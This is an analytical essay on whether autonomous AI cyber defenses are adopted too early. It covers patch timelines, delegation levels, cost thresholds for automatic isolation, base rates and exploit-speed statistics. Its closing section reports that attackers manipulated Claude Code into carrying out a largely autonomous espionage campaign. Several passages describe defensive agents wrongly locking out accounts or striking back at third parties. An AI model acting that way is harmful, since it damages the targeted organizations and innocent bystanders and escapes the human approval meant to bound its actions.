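# Offensive AI and the pressure to deploy autonomous cyber defenses before they are ready

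## Cyber defense, automated action and the argument in outline

Cyber defense means protecting computers, networks and data from break-ins, disruption and theft. Much of the work involves making decisions under uncertainty, such as whether an odd login comes from an employee on holiday or a thief, whether to install a vendor's fix tonight or test it for a week first, and whether to disconnect a server that customers are using because it may have an intruder on it. People have traditionally made the higher-stakes decisions, often in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them.

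Attackers use artificial intelligence (AI) to find flaws, write malicious programs and run intrusions. Defenders use it to search their own software and sort through alerts, and many also let machines act on the results. Defensive autonomy is authority for a machine to take defensive actions, such as blocking traffic or installing a fix, without a human approving each one. Critics worry that attackers' speed is pushing organizations to grant this authority too early. Rushing can cause damage even when people stay in charge. After a run of outages in November 2026, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the race to patch flaws found by AI can itself cause glitches, though the US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or malicious.

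### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method or program for doing so, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Usually, someone finds the flaw and reports it to the software's maker, who writes a patch that is released at about the same time as a public notice. Every organization that runs the software must then install the patch itself. Risk usually rises when the patch and notice are published, because attackers can learn from the notice where to look.

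A flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, went through all of this in less than two weeks. It let an outsider run commands on an affected server without logging in. According to *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on November 29, 2025, and security staff at Meta confirmed it the next day. The React team had a fix by December 1 and spent two days checking it with hosting companies, which also put temporary protections in place. On December 3 the team published the patch and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182, its number in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw soon became known as React2Shell.

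Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, saw scanning and attempted exploitation within hours of the flaw's disclosure, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) records that a working exploit was circulating in public after about 30 hours. Security researchers call the interval between a flaw's disclosure (or its patch) and its first use in an attack the time to exploit, which is negative when the attack comes first.

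Inside an organization the work takes longer. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the steps. Staff need to know what software they run, down to individual components, to learn whether the flaw affects them. They then assess the risk and choose a response. To patch, they obtain the patch, confirm that it is authentic, test it, schedule the installation with change managers and the affected business units, install it, and check that it has taken effect. A patch may have to wait for a planned outage, updates to neighboring software, certification in a regulated industry, or more urgent patches. In the meantime the organization can disable the vulnerable feature, put it behind a firewall or take the machine offline, but somebody has to approve each of those measures too. NIST describes a frequent divide between security staff and business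 owners, who may regard patching as planned downtime that could cause more downtime if it goes wrong.

The React case partly supported the business owners. On December 5, Cloudflare's engineers were enlarging the memory buffer in which their firewall inspects web requests, to catch more attacks on the flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the error affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic it handles and lasted about 25 minutes. On December 11, *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025) announced two more flaws, which researchers had found while attacking the new patches. The original fix still worked against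 React2Shell, but everyone who had hurried to install it had to update again.

### From entry to damage

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion as a sequence that starts with reconnaissance, moves on to choosing a target and exploiting a vulnerability, and ends with the attacker's objective, such as stealing data or destroying systems. On a large network, the intruder spends much of the middle of this sequence spreading between machines, using passwords taken from the first to log in to others until they can reach something worth taking.

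JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national coordination center for computer security incidents, gives a timeline for one server that attackers entered through the React flaw. At 15:52 Japan time on December 5, about two hours before Cloudflare's outage began, somebody installed a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The next morning, an attacker installed a backdoor, a concealed way back in. By that evening the server also had a remote-control program and a tool that ran every hour to give attackers another hidden connection. On the evening of December 7, an attacker replaced the website with a warning in four languages that its owners should patch CVE-2025-55182. The incident came to light two and a half hours later, when a user of the site reported the warning. By then, several groups had compromised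 the server. JPCERT/CC does not mention AI in its account of the case.

More than 54 hours passed between the first coin miner and the discovery. A defender can intervene at several points in such a sequence, and who normally approves the intervention depends on the point.

| Point in the intrusion | What a defender can do | Who normally approves |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry | Install the patch or disable the vulnerable feature | The change manager and the system's business owner |
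| A malicious request arrives | Block it at the firewall | An engineer, who approves the blocking rule in advance |
| Malicious software starts | Stop the program and quarantine the file | Nobody for well-known malware; a SOC analyst in doubtful cases |
| The intruder spreads | Disable an account or isolate a machine | A SOC analyst, often together with the system's owner |
| Damage begins | Shut down the service and restore from backups | Senior managers |

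Disabling accounts and isolating machines are forms of containment, which means cutting off a suspected intrusion. Deciding whether to require human approval is hardest for containment. Isolating a web server cuts off customers as well as any intruder, and the analyst who has to choose often cannot yet tell whether there is an intruder.

### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose that monitoring software finds signs of an intruder on a web server. At the lowest degree of delegation, the machine advises by ranking the alert and suggesting isolation, and a person decides and carries it out. At the second degree, the machine acts after approval, having prepared the isolation for an analyst to approve. Defensive autonomy begins at the third degree, where the machine acts unless vetoed. It isolates the server without waiting for approval, within bounds set beforehand, while a person watches and can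 stop or reverse the action. At the highest degree, the machine acts and reports afterward, and people find out from a log.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses nearly the same scale but adds fully manual work at the bottom, and sets out who holds authority at each level. An operator performs or approves individual actions. A supervisor sets limits for machines that act subject to veto, monitors them and can halt them. An accountable owner decides which actions may run unattended and is responsible for the outcome at every level.

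Ghanem also assigns the degrees to actions rather than whole systems, so one SOC can use all four at once. Sorting and ranking alerts can run unsupervised because they change nothing on the network. Blocking an internet address can run under veto if the block expires automatically. Isolating a production server can also run under veto if automatic restoration exists and has been tested; otherwise, a person should approve it. Ghanem would limit the machine to advising in an industrial control system where an attacker may have influenced what it learned to treat as normal behavior.

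A human is usually said to be "in the loop" when approving actions, "on the loop" when able to veto them, and "out of the loop" otherwise, but authors do not use these terms consistently. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for a level at which AI agents carry out defined tasks by themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional cases.

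Commercial products offer these degrees of automation as settings. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes the settings in Defender for Endpoint, a product that protects company computers. Under "semi" automation, actions on some or all files wait for approval, and an action that nobody approves within seven days lapses as if rejected. Under "full" automation, the product acts on whatever it classifies as malicious, records the action and lets staff undo it. Full automation has been the default for customers who joined on or after August 16, 2020, and Microsoft recommends it to everyone. The name "semi" can mislead, because Microsoft's instructions for automatic attack disruption, a feature that contains attacks, explain that it needs no manual approval even on groups of devices with that setting, although administrators can exclude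 a group. A company that requires approval before a file is removed may therefore already allow the product to contain attacks without approval.

### Fixed rules and agents

Spam filters were diverting messages and antivirus programs were quarantining files without human approval long before the current wave of AI. Each of these tools takes one narrow defensive action when it detects a certain pattern, and its typical mistakes, a lost email or a blocked program, are familiar.

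An AI agent is a system built around a general-purpose model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, looks at the result and plans again. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such agents with classical monitoring, which compares predefined streams of data with fixed thresholds and rules. Without a prewritten sequence of steps, an agent can keep earlier events in memory, widen its search from one suspicious machine to the users and processes connected with it, and fetch more logs when the first signs justify a closer look.

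Some authors reserve the word "autonomy" for this ability. *CAI Fluency* (2025) defines automation as executing predefined tasks and autonomy as adapting intelligently to a changing environment. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) borrows the six levels used for self-driving cars and puts vulnerability scanners and scripted exploits on the lower ones, because they only run through set patterns. Defensive autonomy is a matter of authority, which a system can have without being adaptable, and vice versa. An antivirus program follows fixed patterns but has complete authority over a file, while an agent may choose its own way through an hour-long investigation and be allowed only to write a report. The present dispute is mostly about systems that have both, since nobody can list beforehand everything they might do. Lazer and colleagues rate the security risk of fully agentic systems as very high and call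 them hard to audit.

### The argument

The case that defenders are delegating too early has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Attackers with AI move faster, or in greater numbers, than human-paced defense can handle.
2. Only machines acting without approval can answer in time.
3. Today's systems make too many costly mistakes when unattended.
4. Organizations deploy them anyway and cannot easily go back.

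Conclusion: defensive autonomy arrives too early.

The first premise has well-known supporters. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote that defenders could no longer assume they would have time to patch a flaw after it became known, though they called their forecasts speculation. Sinkewicz (2026), in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, reported a similar view from the security expert Yagub Rahimov, who nevertheless saw no need to panic. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from end to end, but in August TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion article, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent had run entirely by itself.

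For the premise to be true on speed, attackers must get from disclosure to exploit, or from entry to damage, in less time than people need to review and approve a response. For it to be true on numbers, there must be more attacks than the available reviewers can handle, even if each attack is slow. More analysts would help against a flood of slow attacks but not against one that is over in a minute. Analysts are also scarce, and Lazer and colleagues put the worldwide shortage of security staff at close to four million. The premise also requires AI to account for a good part of the change. Attackers began exploiting the React flaw within hours, but mass exploitation of that kind is not by itself evidence that they used AI.

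Advocates of autonomous defense rely on the second premise. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and fix threats at machine speed. Because the premise includes the word "only", it is false if something else would work as well, such as earlier patching, networks that slow an intruder's spread, fixed rules that a person approved in advance, or quicker human review. It may also be true of some actions but not others. Ghanem counts quarantining a machine that is sending out stolen data among the decisions that cannot wait for a person. A patch for an internal payroll system can probably wait for someone to review it.

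The mistakes in the third premise include isolating a healthy server, locking out a legitimate employee, installing a patch that breaks something, and missing a real attack while appearing to have dealt with it. Autonomy is premature, roughly, when acting without human review is expected to do more harm than waiting for it, or when nobody has the evidence to tell. Showing that automated systems make such mistakes is not enough to establish this, because people make them too. The premise is about today's systems, so it can go out of date.

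The fourth premise combines two claims. The first is that organizations grant the authority despite the mistakes. One reason to doubt this comes from Bengio and colleagues, who write that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools difficult to adopt without standard ways of assuring their quality, whereas attackers face no such constraint. The second claim is that the process is a ratchet, in which each step toward autonomy is easier to take than to reverse. An administrator can change a setting back in a minute, so something other than the setting would have to make reversal hard, for instance if the analysts who used to approve actions have left or are out of practice.

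If unattended systems make too many harmful mistakes and organizations deploy them anyway, they have deployed them too early, whatever the attackers are doing. Attackers' speed explains why sensible organizations would do this, and the ratchet explains why the error would last. But the faster attackers move, the more damage a delay does, and the more mistakes a machine can make while still doing better than a person who arrives late. Good evidence for premises 1 and 2 therefore makes premise 3 harder to defend. Advocates of autonomous defense accept that attackers are fast but deny that the machines' mistakes outweigh the benefit of responding quickly. People who doubt that attackers are so fast see much less reason to hurry. Advocates of strict limits can accept that the pressure is real and still hold that it justifies giving machines only narrow authority over actions that somebody can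 undo.

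## When a defensive system is deployed too early

Deploying an autonomous defense is premature if it is expected to leave a company worse off than the alternative, usually having a person check the alert first, or if nobody has enough evidence to tell. This standard does not depend on how long the company took to decide.

Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, describes AI attacks as moving faster than human defenses. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, had already argued that some attacks move far too fast for a person to approve each response. But a fast machine that is usually wrong may do more damage than a slow analyst. Booker and Musman therefore want the machine to weigh costs and benefits according to preferences its operators supply.

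### The action threshold

Suppose a monitoring system flags a server, and the defender can either isolate it now or wait for an analyst to review the alert. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, such as the sales lost while a healthy server is offline, and let *L* be the extra damage an intruder does during the review. Assume for now that the review costs nothing and the analyst is always right.

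Acting at once costs *F* if the alarm is false, which averages out at (1 − *p*) × *F*. Waiting costs *L* if the alarm is real, which averages out at *p* × *L*. (If the alarm is real, the server ends up isolated either way, so the cost of isolating it cancels out.) Acting at once is therefore cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a false alarm and a delay do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. It falls as delays become more harmful and rises as false alarms become more harmful.

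This reasoning predates AI agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derived such a threshold for LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and guessed whether to open the calendar. He assigned a value to each of four outcomes (the assistant acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't). He then found how probable it must be that the user wants the assistant to act for acting and not acting to be equally good.

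Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, did a similar calculation for network security. They took their base rate from a 1998 test that imitated traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions, and assumed that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The best policy was to respond to the detector's alarms, even though only about one in four would have been real on their figures. However, they assumed that the only alternative was to ignore the alarm, so the cost of a miss included everything the intruder went on to do. If an analyst will look at the alarm in half an hour, *L* includes only the damage from that half hour, and the threshold is higher.

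### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose wrongly isolating a server costs $50,000. The threshold is 50% against a slow intruder who does another $50,000 of damage during the review, and 10% against a faster one who does $450,000 in the same time. Suppose instead that the system revokes every credential in the company, so that nobody can log in until the IT staff issue new passwords and keys. If doing that by mistake costs $5 million, the threshold is about 92% even against the faster intruder.

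The comparison also depends on how likely an alert is to be real. Suppose 100,000 raw alerts come in and 100 of them are real. A detector that catches 95% of attacks flags 95 of the real alerts. If it also flags 0.2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, it raises about 200 false alarms. Of the roughly 295 flagged alerts, 32% are real.

| Raw alerts that are real | False-positive rate | Flagged alerts that are real | Isolate at once against the slow intruder? | Isolate at once against the fast intruder? |
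|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 32% | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 5% | No | No |

In the first row, an agent with the same error rate is premature against the slow intruder but ready against the fast one. Readiness therefore depends partly on attackers' speed, and not all autonomy that organizations adopt under pressure is premature. A company that turns on automatic isolation because its attackers have become faster may be right to do so by this calculation. In the second row, though, even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for the agent to be ready against either intruder.

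Faster attacks strengthen the case for autonomy only while the machine can still respond in time. *L* should include only damage that the machine would have prevented, which is what the intruder does between the machine's response and the analyst's. In an incident that Microsoft describes, its Defender product isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. If the attack had done all its damage in the first minute, both Defender and the analyst would have been too late, and *L* would have been zero.

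### How rare real attacks are

People tend to overlook how much the rarity of attacks matters. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, only about 1% of those who test positive are ill, even if the test never misses a case. Neglecting the effect of rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000, but according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still lacks a clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

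The best measurement of the base rate comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They analyzed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing center's SOC between 2018 and 2022. The center's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack, or 1 in 10,000, as in the last row of the table. At this rate, the example's detector would need a false-positive rate below 0.09% to justify isolation against the fast intruder, and below 0.01% against the slow one. The center runs an unusually open research network, so a bank's figures might be quite different. The calculation also assumes that alerts are independent, but one attack can set off hundreds.

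At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that had failed, and 49% were what SOC staff call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate reason. Practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives* also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. A more sensitive detector would not help with benign triggers, because the tool lacks information about the organization, for example that a team is moving a database tonight.

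Developers also tune detectors with a human reader in mind. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a tool that spots malicious commands among the legitimate ones that administrators type. Its developers got many more false positives than they expected, and traced this to the base rate. They still advised against reducing false positives much further, because they thought it better for analysts to sift through extra alerts than to miss an attack. This is sensible for a tool that only advises, but if a company later connects it to an automatic response, the company inherits a setting that the developers chose assuming a person would check the alerts.

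### When review is neither free nor accurate

The simple formula flatters the analyst. Real review costs money, and real analysts dismiss some attacks and act on some false alarms. Let *h* be the cost of reviewing one alert, *w* the share of false alarms on which the analyst acts anyway, *m* the share of real attacks that the analyst dismisses, and *D* the further damage that a dismissed intruder goes on to do. The threshold becomes:

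*p* > ((1 − *w*)*F* − *h*) / ((1 − *w*)*F* + *L* + *mD*)

These corrections all lower the threshold because they make waiting worse. In the slow intruder example, suppose that a review costs $100, the analyst misjudges 10% of real intrusions and 10% of false alarms, and a dismissed intruder does another $500,000 of damage. The threshold drops from 50% to 31%, so modest human error is enough to make the agent whose alerts are real 32% of the time ready, though only just. Alert volume probably makes the error worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites analysts who feel that their judgment deteriorates under a steady stream of false alarms, although this decline was perceived rather than measured.

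The machine's failures, however, raise the threshold. If isolation is late or incomplete and prevents only half of the damage, the threshold against the fast intruder rises from 10% to 18%.

A system that acts without human review often dismisses alerts without it too, and the formula doesn't cover dismissals. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated 73 attacks on a large company. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. Canale then let a language model isolate whatever it confidently judged malicious, close whatever it judged benign and pass the rest to a person. The median fell to 8.9 minutes and the workload to 6 reviews a day, but only 17 attacks were contained.

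The automatic system took 16 actions a day, 2 of them wrongly. The alerts it acted on were therefore real about 88% of the time, well above the threshold for isolating a server in the example. Its isolations seem accurate enough to automate, but it also closed alerts about real attacks, which nobody then looked at. A company with these results could let the model isolate machines and have people decide which alerts to dismiss, though it would lose most of the labor savings.

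Isolating and waiting are rarely the only options, either. Horvitz's assistant could ask the user when it was unsure. A defensive agent can do something milder than isolation, such as making the user of a suspicious session log in again, and leave the rest to the analyst. Suppose that this costs $5,000 if the alarm is false and prevents 60% of the damage during the review if it is real. With alerts that are real 32% of the time, the average costs are:

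| Response | Slow intruder | Fast intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| Wait for review | $16,000 | $145,000 |
| Require a new login, then review | $10,000 | $61,000 |

It is too early to let the system use isolation autonomously against a slow intruder, but not too early to let it use the login check. Isolation is the best of the three responses to a fast intruder, though the login check is still much better than waiting.

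### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that attacks arrive independently of the defense, but attackers can study the defense and trigger it on purpose. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, tested this on a small company network built for the purpose by imitating an intruder using many accounts at once. Microsoft's Defender responded by disabling all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, which left the domain inaccessible, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Microsoft had no comment on the paper, and it advises customers to keep the feature on and exclude particular users or devices where necessary. The formula leaves out this kind of harm because *F* covers only the harm from acting on a false alarm, and Defender was reacting to genuine signs of an attack. A cap on how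 many accounts Defender may disable would have helped where a more accurate detector would not.

Mistakes at different companies may also be linked. If a thousand companies run one vendor's software and it misclassifies the same harmless update, all of them lose the same kind of server in the same hour. The total cost is likely to exceed a thousand times *F*, because the companies all need the same technicians and their customers cannot switch to a competitor that is still running. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 was a small example of a fault that spreads before anyone can notice it.

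A company that works out *F* and *L* will normally count only its own losses. If a hospital's scheduling system goes offline by mistake, patients are harmed as well as the hospital. A company that ignores such harm will set its threshold too low. It can also set the threshold too high if it ignores the harm that delay does to outsiders. Delay was mostly a risk to outsiders in November 2021, when an intruder took over a server at the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied and used it to scan at least 250 outside machines and guess passwords.

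Reversibility limits *F*. The cost of a wrongful isolation is roughly the cost per hour multiplied by the hours until somebody undoes it. Microsoft's automatic isolation is time-limited, and staff can release the computer at any point, so the cost stays small if someone is paying attention. Deleting files or wiping a disk has no such limit, and it may also destroy the evidence that the action was a mistake. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing autonomous cyber defense, therefore separates actions that staff can roll back within a set time from high-impact ones.

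Even a reversible action can cause harm that remains after it is undone. Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server, mistakes this for ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files for extortion) and disconnects the server. The files are actually being renamed as part of an approved migration. Staff can reconnect the server within minutes, but customers have already lost service, and the interrupted migration may leave the data inconsistent.

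### Expected harm and missing evidence

So far the example has assumed that somebody knows the error rates. Often nobody does, so the definition of premature autonomy has two parts. An agent with a measured false-positive rate of 1% is premature because it is expected to do more harm than waiting would. An agent that nobody has tested on the company's network is also premature, even though it may turn out to be excellent, because the company is risking its servers when it could have tested the agent first.

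The usual way to test whether a defensive agent is ready is shadow mode, in which the agent records what it would have done while people continue to make the decisions. Kang and colleagues would require such evidence, along with tests by simulated attackers, before a company can claim to have taken due care. How long this takes depends on how often the agent proposes an action. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its actions are wrongful, a company needs about 300 proposed actions in a row without a mistake. An agent that proposes 16 actions a day, as in Canale's simulation, would need at least 19 days. If an agent proposes to revoke all credentials only once a year, testing that action to the same standard would take about 300 years. Shadow mode can therefore provide good evidence about small, frequent actions but almost none about the rare, drastic ones, for which a company needs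 it most. Simulated attacks can provide some of the missing evidence, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

The case for this standard is much stronger when an action is hard to undo. When an action is easy to undo, a company can learn from its mistakes in live use, and advocates of autonomous defense can fairly object that the standard is one-sided. Few companies have measured how often their analysts are wrong, yet nobody calls human review premature. Intruders may also do damage while a company waits for evidence. Published research will not settle the matter for any company, since Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the 87 core studies in their survey had tested a tool in a working SOC. A false-positive rate from another organization's benchmark is at best a guess at the rate on a company's own network.

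### Five test cases

**Blocking a worm.** A worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine on its own. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, one infection becomes about seven during a 28.7-minute review, so *L* is high and grows quickly. Worms tend to repeat the same behavior, so a known one is easy to recognize, and temporarily blocking one type of traffic does little harm. Automatic blocking is ready here unless the business depends on that traffic, and it doesn't need an AI agent. The supercomputing center has handled some of its alerts automatically since 2020, for instance by blocking the internet addresses involved.

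**Isolating a laptop.** Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device only when the detection is reliable enough to be right 99% of the time. At that accuracy, acting at once is better unless a false alarm does more than 99 times as much harm as a delay during a real attack. If a wrongful isolation costs an employee a day's work worth $1,000, acting at once makes sense when waiting would do more than about $10 of damage. In the incident that took 128 seconds, an intruder had used a legitimate Windows tool on a computer at the sales company QNET to fetch malicious code, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity after the isolation. Nobody can know how much damage would have occurred while waiting for a human analyst. The 99% figure is also Microsoft's own, and if it is an average over many customers, it may not hold for an engineer whose ordinary work looks like an attack. Even so,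 accuracy could be much lower before isolating single laptops became premature. Isolating hundreds of them at once needs its own threshold.

**Installing a patch automatically.** The main uncertainty is whether attackers will use the flaw before staff finish testing the patch. A bad patch can break the system even if no attacker was coming. Suppose the patch has a 2% chance of causing a $200,000 outage that testing would have prevented, and a break-in would cost $400,000. Installing immediately then has an expected cost of $4,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during testing is above 1%. A working exploit for the React flaw was circulating after about 30 hours, so a few days of testing would have been far too risky for a public web server. For an internal payroll system, the chance of a break-in may well be below 1%, which would make automatic installation premature. Companies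 can reduce the risk of a widespread outage by patching a few machines first and stopping if those fail.

In the example, an agent would need to be at least 92% confident that an attack was under way before revoking every credential. Kang and colleagues imagine a case in which maintenance puts a company's clocks slightly out of step, and one-time login codes that depend on the time stop working. An agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and locks everyone out. The researchers would require two people to approve such actions and, by default, limit the agent to measures such as slowing down logins or asking for extra proof of identity.

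The formula by itself doesn't support a ban. If an intruder is about to encrypt the whole company and delay would cost $50 million, the threshold for an action that would cost $5 million if mistaken falls to 9%. The better argument for keeping people in charge rests on three things the formula omits. A company can collect little evidence about an action it almost never takes. A lockout hits everyone at once, including the people who would have to reverse it. An attacker might also provoke one deliberately. These reasons seem strong enough to call unattended mass revocation premature, though a company that can restore access very quickly could reasonably disagree.

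**Striking back at an attacker's machines.** Suppose an agent traces an attack to a computer it could disable. It must be sure both that the attack is real and that the computer is the attacker's, because the computer may belong to another victim. Anyone who had struck back at the machine guessing their passwords in November 2021 would have hit the supercomputing center. If the agent is 95% sure of the attack and 60% sure that the computer is the attacker's own, it has a 57% chance of hitting the right target. The people it hits by mistake never agreed to the risk, and the damage may be permanent. The benefit is also small, because the defender can block the traffic at its own end in the same few seconds, and only what the strike prevents beyond that block counts toward *L*. A faster attacker makes blocking more urgent but adds little to the case for striking back.

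## How fast attackers with AI now move

The danger of waiting for an analyst to review an alert depends on what an attacker can do in the meantime, so the first premise has to be checked against actual times. Security companies publish many such figures, and they vary widely. In November 2026 Nicole Perlroth, a prominent cybersecurity commentator, wrote that the mean time to exploit had fallen to "negative seven days". *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares her figure with two others. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days, and CrowdStrike found that 88% of exploitation with publicly available code happened within 48 hours of the code's release. All three figures can be right, because each company started the clock at a different moment and counted different flaws.

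### From disclosure to the first attack

Perlroth's number almost certainly comes from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimated that the mean time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation was −7 days in 2025, and took this to mean that attackers routinely use a flaw before its patch comes out. Google's researchers measured an average of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

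A mean cannot show what is routine, because a few extreme cases can shift it a lot. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after each patch is released, and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, even though defenders had five days to patch nine of the ten flaws. Mandiant's cases may also be unusual, because organizations tend to call in such a firm after serious break-ins, where the intruder is more likely to know of a flaw that nobody else does.

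The figure is weak evidence about AI. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the great majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures. A negative time also does not support faster patching, because nobody can install a patch before it exists.

VulnCheck's median covers more ordinary cases. The company sells vulnerability data and keeps a list of flaws with evidence of exploitation. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) measured the time from publication in the CVE catalog to the earliest sign of an attack for the 495 flaws added to the list in the first half of 2026. The median was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. Older flaws push the median up, since one published in 2021 and first exploited in spring 2026 counts as a wait of about five years.

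The median time to exploitation fell by a third, seemingly because of flaws that attackers took up after the first month. The share of flaws they used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. The number they used within 31 days stayed at about 200, in line with the 196 and 194 that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025. For flaws taken up after the first month, the difference between 80 and 120 days hardly matters to someone deciding whether a machine may act alone. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, so the counts for recent flaws will probably grow.

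The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of exploited flaws. In its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the security company Rapid7 found that the median time for a flaw to get onto the list fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is more than five times the median, presumably because a minority of flaws took very long.

Rapid7's median time is a small fraction of VulnCheck's, though it should be longer. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the company found evidence of exploitation earlier than CISA in most cases, sometimes by years. The two lists must therefore contain different kinds of flaw. A third of VulnCheck's are in content management systems, the programs that run many websites, and many of those are in WordPress add-ons. VulnCheck also runs deliberately vulnerable servers to see what attackers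 try. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws on those servers, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

CrowdStrike measures time from the publication of working exploit code, so its figure leaves out flaws for which no such code is ever published, which are probably harder to exploit. It can also miss earlier attempts, as with the React flaw, which attackers were trying to use well before the public exploit appeared. The figure still shows that once working code is out, two days is too long to wait. The testing, scheduling and approvals that NIST describes may take longer than that.

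| Figure from | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First exploitation | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Mean −7 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 495 new entries on its list, first half of 2026 | Median 80 days |
| Rapid7 | Disclosure | Entry on CISA's list | Flaws on CISA's list | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 days |
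| CrowdStrike | Release of public exploit code | Exploitation | Only flaws with public code | 88% within 48 hours |

All four companies sell security products or services, and alarming numbers help sales. Garrity, the least alarmed of the four, calls the newest AI models' capabilities overhyped relative to the evidence so far.

### Inside the network

Kutscher reports that the median time intruders took to hand access to a second criminal group after first breaking in fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025.

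The 22 seconds is the time it takes one criminal group to hand its access to another. It is different from breakout time, the industry's term for how long an intruder needs to spread from one machine to the next. Some criminals specialize in getting in, often through malicious advertisements, and sell or pass on the access to others who steal data or deploy ransomware. There is now little left to hand over because the specialists tend to install the second group's tools during the first infection, which doesn't require AI.

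Defenders now have less time to respond. An analyst could once leave a minor malware alert until the afternoon and still deal with it before the ransomware group arrived. Kutscher found that 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 began with an earlier compromise of this kind, twice the share in 2024.

Other attackers, such as spies who want to read a ministry's email for a year, have good reason to move slowly, because bursts of activity attract attention. The median time intruders spent in a network before anyone detected them rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. Speed is therefore a reason to use unattended containment mainly against criminals who want to encrypt or steal data and leave.

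### What AI has done in real attacks

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. According to CRN's *How Autonomous AI Cyberattacks Will Transform Security*, attackers linked to China manipulated Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into carrying out a largely autonomous series of steps, from reconnaissance to removing data. They targeted a few dozen organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI did as much as 90% of the work, but that figure doesn't measure how fast the attacks moved. If the rest of the work consists of decisions that have to wait for a person, the speed of an attack still depends on how quickly that person makes them.

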